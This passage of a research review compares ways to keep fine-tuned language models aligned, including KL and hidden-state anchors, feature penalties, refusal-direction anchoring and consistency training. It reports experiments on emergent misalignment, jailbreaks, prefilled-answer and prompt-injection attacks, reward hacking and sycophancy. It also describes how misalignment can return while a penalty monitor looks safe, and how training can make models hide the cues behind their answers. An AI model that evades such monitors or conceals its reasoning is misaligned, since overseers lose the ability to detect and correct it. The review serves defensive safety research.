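LDIFS seems to have hardly affected the model, so its poor result doesn't show that hidden states are the wrong thing to match. A penalty that held the model tightly in the wrong places should at least have interfered with something, but LDIFS didn't. The model had learned to give harmful legal advice, and on held-out legal questions it did so 22.7% of the time without a defence, 22.0% with LDIFS and 8.7% with KL.

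Kaczér and colleagues tried five weights for each penalty, from 0.01 to 1. These are the rates of general misalignment after training on the legal data:

| Weight | LDIFS | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.83% | 23.50% |
| 0.03 | 26.00% | 18.38% |
| 0.1 | 26.89% | 2.96% |
| 0.3 | 25.33% | 0.04% |
| 1.0 | 26.75% | 0.17% |

LDIFS gave much the same result at every weight tested, and 1.0 was chosen because it was the largest. In the KL column, most of the effect appeared between 0.03 and 0.1, so a sweep that stopped at 0.03 would have made KL look like a poor defence on this dataset. LDIFS may have a similar threshold above 1.0.

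A weight of 1 on one loss also can't be compared with a weight of 1 on another. In the image experiments, LDIFS had a weight of 10. If the language version also scaled each layer's activations to length one, the residual stream's few outsized coordinates could easily have made the penalty tiny. Suppose training changes a hidden state from (100, 10, 0) to (100, 0, 10). Both smaller coordinates change completely, but the squared distance after scaling is only 0.02.

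A coding error that stopped the penalty's gradient from reaching the weights would produce the same flat results. Kaczér and colleagues don't report how far the hidden states moved, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Their experiment is good evidence that output matching can prevent emergent misalignment, but it tells us very little about what a strong internal anchor would do.

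### What the KL penalty cost

To test whether the defences obstruct harmless learning, Kaczér and colleagues created an arithmetic task in which the operators change meaning. In the first altered version, plus and times swap meanings, so the model has to learn that 4 + 2 is 8. Plain fine-tuning reached 30.0% accuracy and LDIFS 29.4%, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty scored 0.0%. On two other altered versions, plain fine-tuning scored 34% and 38%, and KL scored 1% and 0%. When the operators kept their usual meanings, KL did better than plain fine-tuning, with 48.2% against 37.0%.

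LDIFS's good score here is more evidence of weakness than of gentleness. KL's failure is harder to explain, because a weight of 0.1 looks too small to forbid the new answers. Suppose the reference is certain that 4 + 2 is 6 and the training data say 8. If both losses are averages per token, the total is

−log q(8) − 0.1 log q(6)

which is lowest when the model gives the new answer a probability of 1/1.1, or 91%. If the KL divergence runs in the other direction, and the reference gives 8 a probability of one in a million, the best compromise is still about 69%. So either the penalty was effectively much larger than its weight implies, perhaps because the code added it up over tokens instead of averaging it, or training ended before the model reached the compromise.

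The problem did not appear on a more realistic task that was also unfamiliar to the model, answering questions about texts in Faroese. The model scored 0% before fine-tuning, 41.6% after plain fine-tuning, 39.5% with LDIFS and 44.6% with KL. Scores from five runs of plain fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so KL may have helped. KL may have caused failure only on the arithmetic task because that task contradicts what the model knows, while learning Faroese adds to it.

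In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, increasing the weight of the KL penalty reduced the improvement. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66% to 91% without the penalty, to 88% with a weight of 0.1, and to 78% with a weight of 0.3. With a weight of 1, it fell to 61%.

The KL penalty removed about 92% of the general misalignment, but it also removed between 31% and 62% of the harmful behaviour that the training data directly taught. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback because they want a defence that lets a model learn any task. A company might welcome the effect when the data are harmful, but the penalty applies to harmful and useful tasks alike.

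### Mixing in other data

The best method overall in the study was to mix ordinary examples into the harmful ones. Kaczér and colleagues took harmless questions and answers from a general dataset and scored each by how much worse misaligned models predicted the answer than the aligned model did:

score = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / (aligned loss + ε)

The small constant ε stops answers with an unusually low aligned loss from dominating the ranking. They had trained the misaligned models on subjects other than the one under test. They then discarded refusals, which had made the trained model's answers less coherent, and added the highest-scoring examples until these made up 5% of the training data.

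This reduced general misalignment to between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the model still learned both the harmful tasks and the altered arithmetic. But 11% to 15% of its general answers were incoherent, compared with at most 2.3% under KL and 11% to 23% with no defence. On the 32-billion-parameter model, 5% of extra data was also less effective than KL after medical and security training, though 20% reduced misalignment to just over 1% on both.

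In another version, the original model answered randomly chosen harmless prompts, and the model in training learned from those answers. This amounts to output distillation from the reference on inputs unrelated to the task. With 5% of such data, the smaller model's misalignment fell to between 0.8% and 4.5%, with no drop in performance on the harmful tasks. Kaczér and colleagues did not compute the KL or LDIFS penalty on such prompts, so it is unclear how much either would have improved with better inputs.

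### Holding a few features instead of all of them

A narrower internal penalty has done much better than LDIFS. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, restrained 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a dictionary of about 131,000. They chose the 20 in three steps:

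1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned. On 44 test prompts, they recorded the 250 features whose activity had risen most and the 250 whose activity had fallen most.
2. They added each feature's direction to the hidden states of the original model, to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted it in the misaligned model, to see whether it cured it. For features that had fallen, they did the reverse.
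3. They compared the features with the largest effects at the strongest setting that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the best 20.

They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those features. If zₖ is the activity of feature k and z̄ₖ its activity in the frozen original on the same text, the penalty is

Σ max(0, zₖ − z̄ₖ)² over the features that had risen, plus

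Σ max(0, z̄ₖ − zₖ)² over the features that had fallen

A feature is penalized only when it moves towards misalignment, and the rest of the hidden state is unconstrained.

Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to 29 new prompts were misaligned after training on harmful financial advice. A penalty weight of 1,000 reduced this to 21%. A weight of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. The same 20 features also helped reduce misalignment from other kinds of harmful training data. Across six subjects, a weight of 13,000 removed 93% of the misalignment on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the harmful training task fell by a relative 4%. KL penalties, at weights from 0.01 to 1, lowered task performance more for the same reduction in misalignment.

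These results help with the puzzle about LDIFS. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also computed their penalty on harmful training data, so harmful inputs alone don't make an internal anchor useless. They used penalty weights in the thousands, which shows how large the weight on an internal loss may have to be when the differences it multiplies are small.

The choice of features also mattered. Penalising 20 random features did nothing, and penalising the 20 whose activity had changed most helped only partly. The random control is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on most text, and penalising an inactive feature has almost no effect. The control using the most-changed features is more informative, since those features were both active and changing. Evidently, many of the changes that fine-tuning makes inside a model have little to do with misalignment,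 and LDIFS penalises all of them.

The protection was much weaker when Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the whole procedure at the last layer, although the autoencoder for that layer came from a slightly different version of the model. A penalty at layer 20 can't constrain the layers above it, so they tried freezing layers 21 to 32. Misalignment then fell from 38% to 3%, with hardly any increase in incoherent answers.

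### Holding the refusal direction

Losing refusals after training on harmless data is a more common kind of damage than emergent misalignment. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) anchors a single direction in each layer to try to prevent this loss.

They find the direction by averaging a layer's hidden states over malicious requests, subtracting the average over harmless ones, and scaling the result to length one. Strengthening this component of the hidden state makes a model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. During ordinary fine-tuning the direction itself turned, most sharply in the first pass through the data. To hold it in place, Du and colleagues penalised changes in how far each hidden state h extends along the original direction r:

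penalty = Σ | r · h − r · h₀ |

where h₀ is the hidden state before training and the sum covers all layers and all answer tokens. The difference is not squared, so the penalty resists even small changes at full strength.

They fine-tuned three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on about 17,000 harmless examples of reasoning and general conversation. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over two sets of plain malicious requests and four jailbreak methods, which disguise a request or add instructions to avoid a refusal. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

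| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| No constraint | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Mild constraint throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong constraint early, then none | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong early constraint and safety data | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within a point of unconstrained training in every case. A strong constraint throughout training reduced the attacks more than a mild one but hurt performance on the task.

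Du and colleagues computed a penalty on one direction per layer using only harmless text. It still prevented about half of the damage on Llama 2 and Qwen2, which is encouraging for anchoring without harmful prompts. On Llama 3, the same mild penalty prevented very little of the damage.

The last row adds 1,000 safety examples to the training data. On Llama 2, training on those examples without any constraint gave 35.3%, so the data and the constraint worked better together than separately. Du and colleagues don't report that comparison for the other two models, and the large improvement on Llama 3 may be mostly due to the data.

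The constraint on its own was less effective against deliberately harmful training data. When the data included 100 examples of compliance with malicious requests, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 67.1% of the time without a constraint, 56.0% with the mild constraint and 39.8% with the strong early one. Adding the safety data lowered the rate to 15.2%.

### Holding a few words of the output

Output penalties can be selective too. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* compares a model before and after alignment training and identifies about 50 "safety tokens" that become more probable in its responses to harmful requests. They include "I", "cannot" and "assistant". In the unaligned Qwen2.5-7B, adding 5 to the logits of these tokens reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to random tokens resulted in a rate of 35.0%.

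The method, PACT, applies a KL penalty to those tokens alone. One experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news articles, using 5,000 training examples, 500 of which were harmful. Starting with the third row, each row of the table adds one component to the row above. The two middle columns give the share of harmful requests that succeeded on two benchmarks.

| Penalty | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | News accuracy |
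|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 83.7% | 89.9% |
| KL on the whole vocabulary | 73.0% | 36.7% | 89.3% |
| KL on safety tokens only | 69.0% | 25.9% | 88.5% |
| More weight on the most important tokens | 51.5% | 18.9% | 89.2% |
| Reference also run without the prompt | 10.5% | 6.7% | 88.7% |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens helped only a little on HarmBench. By far the largest improvement came from the last row's change to the reference model's input. In ordinary KL matching, the reference is given a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, and predicts how that answer continues. Even a well-aligned model may give little probability to a refusal at that point, so the penalty can train the fine-tuned model not to refuse. PACT therefore also runs the reference on the partial answer alone and mixes the two predictions.

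The mixture gives the second prediction more weight when the model in training seems less confident about how to refuse. But under the paper's formula, that weight stays between 27% and 73% in the first few tokens of an answer, so the second prediction always has a substantial influence there, even on harmless examples. This may explain why accuracy was slightly lower with PACT (88.6%) than without it (90.9%) when the news data contained nothing harmful.

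Whole-vocabulary KL looks much worse here than in the experiments on emergent misalignment, but the two studies measure different things. PACT's harmful examples directly teach the model to comply with harmful requests, and the benchmarks then count how often it complies. The closest equivalent in Kaczér and colleagues' study is harmful advice on the subject the model was trained on, and KL also left 38% to 69% of that in place. KL seems much better at stopping bad behaviour from spreading than at stopping a model from learning what it is shown.

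*Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) uses an even smaller set of words, penalising the squared change in the logits of "I", "cannot" and "can't", separately or together. After training on Alpaca, a large set of harmless instructions, Llama 2 gave harmful responses 23.7% of the time with ordinary LoRA and 2.9% with the penalty on "I". After training on 100 very harmful examples, the rate was 62.3% without the penalty and 0.0% with it. Llama 3's rate fell from 47.3% to 13.5% with the penalty on "I" alone, 7.7% with "cannot" and 4.0% with both.

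One or two words have a remarkably large effect, but the method protects a habit of phrasing. A model could be losing its values and still pass these tests by saying "I cannot" to obviously harmful requests. Bach and Tran also use larger weights for data they consider risky and smaller ones for harmless data, so users of the method must know in advance which kind they have. Accuracy was as good as ordinary LoRA's or better, but those results come from training on commonsense questions with a small weight of 0.1. Larger weights may reduce accuracy.

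### How long the protection lasts

All these methods restrain a model while it is trained with the penalty, but companies often fine-tune a model several times, and customers may train it again without the penalty. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo et al., 2026), cited by Kaczér and colleagues, found that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment but that the misalignment spreads again after minimal further training without it.

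Soligo and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment suggests why. They found that a model's weights need to change less for it to become harmful in general than for it to become harmful on one subject only, and that the general solution is also more stable. A KL penalty can keep a model away from that solution, but the solution remains close by, and further training on the harmful data moves the model towards it once the penalty is removed.

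Other results suggest that early protection can last. Du and colleagues applied a strong constraint early in training and then turned it off, and it still did better than a mild constraint that stayed on. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, report a similar result for subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. They instructed teacher models to favour an animal, such as dragons or otters. The teachers then wrote solutions to mathematics problems without mentioning the animal. Students trained on those solutions became more likely to name it as their favourite.

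Yanagisawa and colleagues kept a KL penalty at full strength for the first of three passes through the data and then reduced it steadily to zero. Averaged over five models, the probability of naming the animal rose by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3.3 without the penalty. The students' mathematics scores improved almost as much with the penalty as without it (22.2 and 23.0 points). Switching the penalty off after the first pass also worked well, but applying it only in the last pass did worse than keeping it constant.

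However, they averaged the animal's probability over all of training, so a method that only delayed the trait would still score well. The data also exert much less pressure than harmful advice does, because a fondness for otters is a faint by-product of training on another model's arithmetic, and the model can learn the arithmetic without it. Du and colleagues also trained on mostly harmless data, and their early constraint held up less well when they added examples of compliance. Early protection may therefore last when the later data are neutral but fade when they push the model toward harmful behavior.

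An internal anchor can fail even while its penalty is still applied. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for a second pass through the financial advice with a penalty weight of 3,000, misalignment returned to about 32%. The 20 features stayed where they should have been and the penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so anyone monitoring the penalty would have thought the model was safe.

They then investigated how the misalignment had returned. It still returned when they froze all the layers above layer 20, so it didn't depend on changes to those layers. In another test, they ran the original model alongside the misaligned one and, for each new token, replaced the misaligned model's whole hidden state at layer 20 with the original's. This eliminated misaligned answers without making any answers incoherent. The harmful signal was therefore present in the hidden state at layer 20, but in directions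 that the 20 features didn't cover. A new search found other features there that could steer the model towards misalignment, with a bit more than half the effect of the first set. Penalising 100 features from both searches kept misalignment lower during long training.

This is the strongest hint so far that matching a whole hidden state could protect a model where matching selected features fails. It doesn't prove this, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the hidden states on the test prompts themselves, which a training penalty can't do. A penalty strong enough to keep the whole state from changing might also prevent the model from learning its task.

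Emergent misalignment may be less stable than these experiments assume. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few aligned examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once and to stop it from becoming misaligned again. Much of this depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the lengths were equal, the same models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper also found only limited evidence for a stable internal signature of misalignment, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that 20 features worked across six subjects. Response length could also explain some of the success of mixing in ordinary data, since ordinary answers may differ from harmful ones in length as well as in content.

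## Which parts of an aligned model are worth matching?

LDIFS matched whole hidden states and prevented no emergent misalignment, while a penalty on 20 chosen features prevented most of it. The choice of target may therefore matter as much as how strongly the anchor matches it. The most direct comparisons of targets come from consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore misleading text in its prompt.

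Consistency training uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt might be a multiple-choice question, and the wrapped prompt might add a remark that the user prefers a wrong answer. A frozen copy of the original model processes the clean prompt. Training moves the model's outputs or internals on the wrapped prompt closer to the frozen copy's on the clean prompt.

Consistency training resembles anchoring because the original model supplies the target, so nobody has to write example answers. But an anchor is meant to keep a model from changing, while consistency training is meant to correct something the original model already does wrong. The consistency loss therefore starts above zero and affects training from the first step. The results show which targets can repair a behaviour, which is only indirect evidence about which targets would protect one.

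### Matching hidden states on a wrapped prompt

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. In the output version, the original model answers the clean prompt, and the model in training learns to give that answer to the wrapped prompt. The activation version, which they introduced, uses the loss

L = average over ℓ and t of ‖ hₗ,ₜ(wrapped; θ) − hₗ,ₜ(clean; θ₀) ‖²

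where hₗ,ₜ is the hidden state at layer ℓ and token t, θ is the current weights and θ₀ the frozen original ones. If the two prompts were identical, this would be an ordinary squared-error anchor.

Before training, the researchers tested whether hidden states from clean prompts would reduce sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user's wrong suggestion. They ran Gemma 2 2B on wrapped prompts and replaced its hidden states with those from the clean prompts, a technique called activation patching. Without patching, the model avoided sycophancy 49% of the time. Patching every layer raised this to 86%, and patching layer 20 alone raised it to 65%.

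One layer thus gave less than half of the improvement. Clean states for every prompt token at layer 20 give the later layers a clean prompt to process, but the answer tokens have also attended to the prompt in the layers below, where the misleading remark is still present. With an anchor on a single layer near the top, the remark could still affect the answer in the same way.

Training was less stable than patching. When Irpan and colleagues matched the hidden states at all token positions, the model's behaviour diverged. They don't explain why, but the added text probably put different words at many of the compared positions. They solved the problem by matching only the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. These tokens come after the misleading text and can attend to it, so their hidden states differ even though the words are the same. An anchor gives both models the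 same text, so it doesn't need this fix.

Activation matching and output matching worked about equally well on sycophancy. Gemma 3 27B avoided it 67.8% of the time before training, 80.1% after activation matching and 79.5% after output matching. Output matching was far more effective against jailbreaks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the jailbreak success rate on one benchmark fell from 67.8% to 52.2% with activation matching and to 2.9% with output matching. But after output matching, the model also answered fewer harmless requests that look harmful. It answered 98.1% of these before training, 95.2% after activation matching and 73.1% after output matching.

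Irpan and colleagues also tracked both losses during each kind of training. Output matching moved the hidden states on the paired prompts further apart, and activation matching barely reduced the output loss. The two methods can evidently produce similar behaviour through different internal changes.

### Four targets compared

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two more internal targets. The first is each head's attention weights, which MiniLM also matched, but they measured the distance with a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. The second is the feed-forward block's activations before its second matrix, which they compared by cosine similarity. They froze the feed-forward weights and trained only the attention matrices, so the model had to change which information attention passed on.

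They tested the targets on three failures. For sycophancy, they measured how much more often a model chose a wrong answer when the prompt hinted at it. The table gives the share of this increase that remained after training, averaged over five models. The second test was a prefilled-answer attack, in which someone writes the beginning of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. The table shows how many percentage points the attack added to the rate of compliance with harmful requests. In the last test, a user rejected every response for 20 turns without giving a reason, which tends to make Gemma models produce text that resembles distress. The table gives the share of final responses that an AI judge scored at 5 or more out of 10 for frustration.

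| Target | Sycophancy remaining | Prefill, Llama 3.1 8B | Prefill, Gemma 3 27B | Frustration, everyday requests | Frustration, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 100% | 52 | 36 | 62.4% | 89.3% |
| Hidden states | 4% | 50 | 80 | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| Attention weights | 1.9% | 46 | 36 | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Feed-forward activations | 19% | – | – | 88.8% | 94.7% |
| Outputs | 78% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

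Internal targets nearly eliminated this form of sycophancy, while output matching had little effect on it. But the gap is suspiciously large. Irpan and colleagues found the two methods about equally effective on Gemma 3 4B, whereas in Gautam and colleagues' test, output matching barely changed the effect of a hint (0.520 before and 0.524 after). Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so output matching may have needed different settings in the other test. The internal methods also helped much less on another sycophancy test, where the original models agreed with the user 90% of the time and all four methods left the rate between 78% and 84%.

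Of the internal targets, attention matching worked best against jailbreaks, but it could also make a model more vulnerable. On one benchmark, it reduced successful attacks on four of the five models. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, had refused almost everything beforehand, and its attack success rate rose from 6% to 27%.

Matching feed-forward activations at every layer removed 87% of the sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B, compared with 83% for the last half and 80% for the last quarter. Attention matching did just as well with the last quarter alone. The distance measure mattered more. For the feed-forward target, cosine removed 87%, squared error 69%, and squared error on vectors scaled to length one only 33%.

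Gautam and colleagues also tried mixing attention matching with an output anchor, a KL penalty towards the original model on general text. On unfamiliar kinds of bias, even a small proportion of this penalty raised the remaining effect of a hint from 2.3 to 10.2 percentage points, and a large proportion raised it to 27.9. The anchor preserved the original model's behaviour, including the sycophancy they were trying to remove.

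### Why internal matching failed on responses

The failure on prefilled answers occurs because tokens attend only to earlier tokens. The inserted words come after the prompt, so the prompt's hidden states and attention weights are the same with and without the attack. The internal loss is therefore zero even though the model is about to comply. A loss of zero should have changed nothing, so the rise from 36 to 80 points in Gemma is puzzling.

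Output matching works because it is applied at the positions where the inserted words have an effect. At every position in the inserted text, Gautam and colleagues trained the model towards the original model's prediction for the first word of its answer. For a harmful request, that word usually begins a refusal. They also added a small loss on examples of refusals, so the perfect score isn't due to matching alone.

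The frustration test has a different problem: most of the matched tokens had no proper counterpart in the clean prompt. To capture the effect of repeated rejection, Gautam and colleagues matched hidden states over the question, the latest response and the latest rejection, typically about 600 tokens, but the clean prompt contained only the question. They also argue that internal losses weight every coordinate equally, when only a few may carry the behaviour. Output matching avoids both problems because it trains the model on a calm answer without specifying the internal state that should produce it.

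Internal matching clearly made the model worse on everyday requests. On the puzzles, the share of highly frustrated final responses hardly changed, but the average frustration score over the whole conversation rose from 4.5 to between 5.3 and 6.1. Some of the harm may come from fine-tuning in general. A control model trained on ordinary instructions without matching also got worse on everyday requests (from 62.4% to 78.4%), although it improved on the puzzles.

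Another test measured whether a model would take on the identity of a historical or fictional figure, and express that figure's values, after being given harmless biographical facts about the figure. With 32 facts about a harmful figure, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did so 93% of the time. Output matching and feed-forward matching each reduced that rate to 0%, hidden-state matching to 39% and attention matching to 49%. But when the facts described a benign figure such as Marie Curie, feed-forward matching also lowered the model's alignment score from 90 to 60, while output matching raised it to 100.

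### A shared route through the residual stream

The three internal methods penalise different things but change the model in similar ways. Gautam and colleagues ran Gemma 3 4B on 300 prompts containing a wrong suggestion and measured the average shift in activations that each method caused. At layer 13, the shifts from the three internal methods had pairwise cosine similarities of about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the feed-forward output. The shift from output matching was nearly unrelated to them at layer 13 and pointed partly in the opposite direction at layer 28.

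All four methods changed behaviour through the residual stream. When Gautam and colleagues added a method's shift at an early layer and then cancelled its effect on the residual stream at a later layer, the model's behaviour returned almost to the original. So an attention loss and a hidden-state loss may make much the same correction, at least for sycophancy. If so, choosing between internal targets matters less than choosing between internals and outputs.

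They also copied a single hidden state, at layer 26, from a model trained with hidden-state matching into the untrained one. They used prompts on which the trained model answered correctly and the untrained one gave the suggested wrong answer. Copying the state corrected 78% of the untrained model's answers. This is weaker evidence for anchoring one layer than it seems, because the state came from the last token of the prompt, just before the model names its choice, and by layer 26 it may already contain the answer. The experiment shows that the correction passes through this point, but it doesn't show that a penalty there would have produced the correction.

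Irpan and colleagues found no benefit from combining output and internal matching on Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the two may make different corrections. Jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time with output matching alone and 6.6% with both losses. The researchers suspect that the output loss outweighed the activation loss, which had a weight of only 0.0001. Gautam and colleagues combined only internal targets, either alternating between two objectives or applying one after the other, and found no consistent gain over the better one alone. The best of these had already reduced the effect of a hint almost to zero, so there was little left to gain.

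### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The advantage of output matching on jailbreaks may not hold for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared output matching with hidden-state matching on five of these models. They matched the hidden states of all layers at only the six or so formatting tokens between the request and the reasoning, whereas output matching had to cover the whole chain of thought.

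They then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, and activation matching held up better in most cases. For example, one test used prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the model reads as data. On a fixed set of these attacks against GPT-OSS-20B, 4.4% succeeded with output matching and 29.6% with activation matching. But when the attacks came from the trained attacker, 57.4% succeeded with output matching and 37.0% with activation matching. For Phi-4-reasoning, however, output matching was more robust, though it reduced performance on ordinary tasks.

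Shah and colleagues also replaced the defended models' reasoning with the undefended model's reasoning, which argued for complying. The models trained on outputs often complied, while those trained on activations continued to refuse. This complicates the lesson from prefilled answers. An internal loss can't train a model on text inserted after the prompt, but it can strengthen a refusal before the response begins, and that refusal can apparently survive such text. Shah and colleagues suggest that output training makes a safe answer depend on safe reasoning, so the answer changes when the reasoning does.

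### Matching more than the intended behaviour

Output matching can also teach a model to hide what influenced its answer. The original model's answer to a clean prompt never mentions a misleading cue, because the prompt contains none. A model that learns to copy this answer therefore learns not to mention the cue, even if it still follows the cue. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found this in both models they tested. After output matching, the models mentioned the cue substantially less often in cases where it had changed their answers. The researchers expect activation matching to have the same effect but did not test it.

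Their alternative matches only how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a model picks the suggested wrong answer in 40% of its responses to a wrapped prompt and in 5% of those to the clean one. Reinforcement learning then gives each response to the wrapped prompt the reward

reward = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

where p is 0.40, p_ref is 0.05, and T is 1 if the response picks the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. Following the suggestion earns −0.21 and ignoring it earns +0.14, and the reward doesn't depend on anything else in the response. On unfamiliar cues this reduced bias as much as output matching in one model and more in the other, and the models largely continued to mention the cues. It used only 64 questions, but each one required 256 sampled responses.

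An ordinary anchor is less likely to cause this kind of concealment, since the reference receives the same cue and can mention it. Matching a rate could still be useful in an anchor, for example to hold a model's refusal rate steady while letting its wording vary. Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward that ties a behaviour to its initial rate, but they did not use it in their experiments.

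### Faults in the reference

Consistency training assumes that the original model behaves well on clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues warn that if it doesn't, the training could make a model consistently unsafe. For their jailbreak training, they kept only requests that the original model refused when the requests were stated plainly.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens without that assumption. They made 108 flawed models by fine-tuning seven open models, of 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs and measured how often each fault appeared before and after. Five of the methods train a model on its own answers after it has selected, scored or revised them. The other two are activation and output matching, and the table gives their average effects in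 percentage points.

| Fault | Activation matching | Output matching |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Matching a flawed model to itself usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but tended to make sycophancy worse. Activation matching reduced sycophancy in only 10% of its runs and output matching in 35%. Africa and Mani say these results conflict with Irpan and colleagues' because Irpan and colleagues' models mostly gave good answers to clean prompts, while their own models' clean answers were often already sycophantic. This explanation is incomplete, because their example of a clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and offers no opinion to agree with.

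One hypothesis is that consistency training suppresses brittle faults, which vary from one context to the next, and strengthens coherent ones, which stay the same. The evidence comes from comparing the answers of an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This measures agreement between models of different sizes, not stability within one model, so it supports the hypothesis only loosely.

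A control experiment suggests that training on its own answers isn't enough to make a model more sycophantic. When the flawed models trained on one unselected answer per prompt, sycophancy fell by 0.7 points and reward hacking by 7.1. Prior instruction tuning also seemed to protect models. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama 3.1 models but left it almost unchanged (−0.2 points) in the instruction-tuned versions.

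An anchor to a flawed reference would probably hold a fault at its existing level, because it compares the two models on the same prompt. Consistency training, by contrast, can spread a fault from clean prompts to wrapped ones. The anchor would also hinder later attempts to correct the fault, as the KL penalty did when Gautam and colleagues mixed it with attention matching. The faults most likely to survive alignment tests may be coherent ones. Africa and Mani did not test deceptive models, but they expect deception to be a coherent fault.

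A reference can be useful even if it is safe only in some contexts. Gautam and colleagues studied models that had been trained on harmful advice with a system prompt describing the bad behaviour. The models behaved well without that prompt, but when it was restored they gave misaligned answers 29% to 40% of the time in one set of tests. Training each model with the prompt present, on fewer than 200 of the answers it had given without it, brought that rate close to zero. An anchor could similarly use a partly flawed reference by matching it only on prompts where developers have checked its behaviour.

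### Prompt targets and response targets

Gautam and colleagues conclude that internal targets suit failures caused by how a model processes misleading text in a prompt, and that output targets suit behaviour spread over a whole response or conversation. For an anchor, this would mean matching hidden states to protect a model's recognition of harmful requests, and matching outputs to protect the advice it gives over several paragraphs. This division is a rule of thumb at best, because it fits the KL penalty's success against emergent misalignment, which appears in the content of open-ended answers, but not the success of the penalty on 20 internal features.

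The rule may also understate how well internal anchors can work. Internal matching failed on prefilled answers because the loss covered only the prompt, and on frustration partly because the two texts didn't correspond. An anchor can give both models the same prompt and response, so every token has a counterpart, including those in the response. But the objection about irrelevant coordinates still applies, and even an aligned reference may continue a harmful answer once it has begun, which is the problem PACT addressed.

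The last few tokens before a response look like a promising place for an internal penalty. Six of them were enough to strengthen refusals in Shah and colleagues' reasoning models, and the penalty takes little compute because it doesn't depend on the length of the answer. Their training also included a small anchor of this kind, a second loss that matched the model to its frozen original on identical harmless prompts. They report that this loss helped preserve the models' usefulness, particularly with output matching. But they applied it only while training the defence, and they say it is unclear how the defended models would behave after further fine-tuning.
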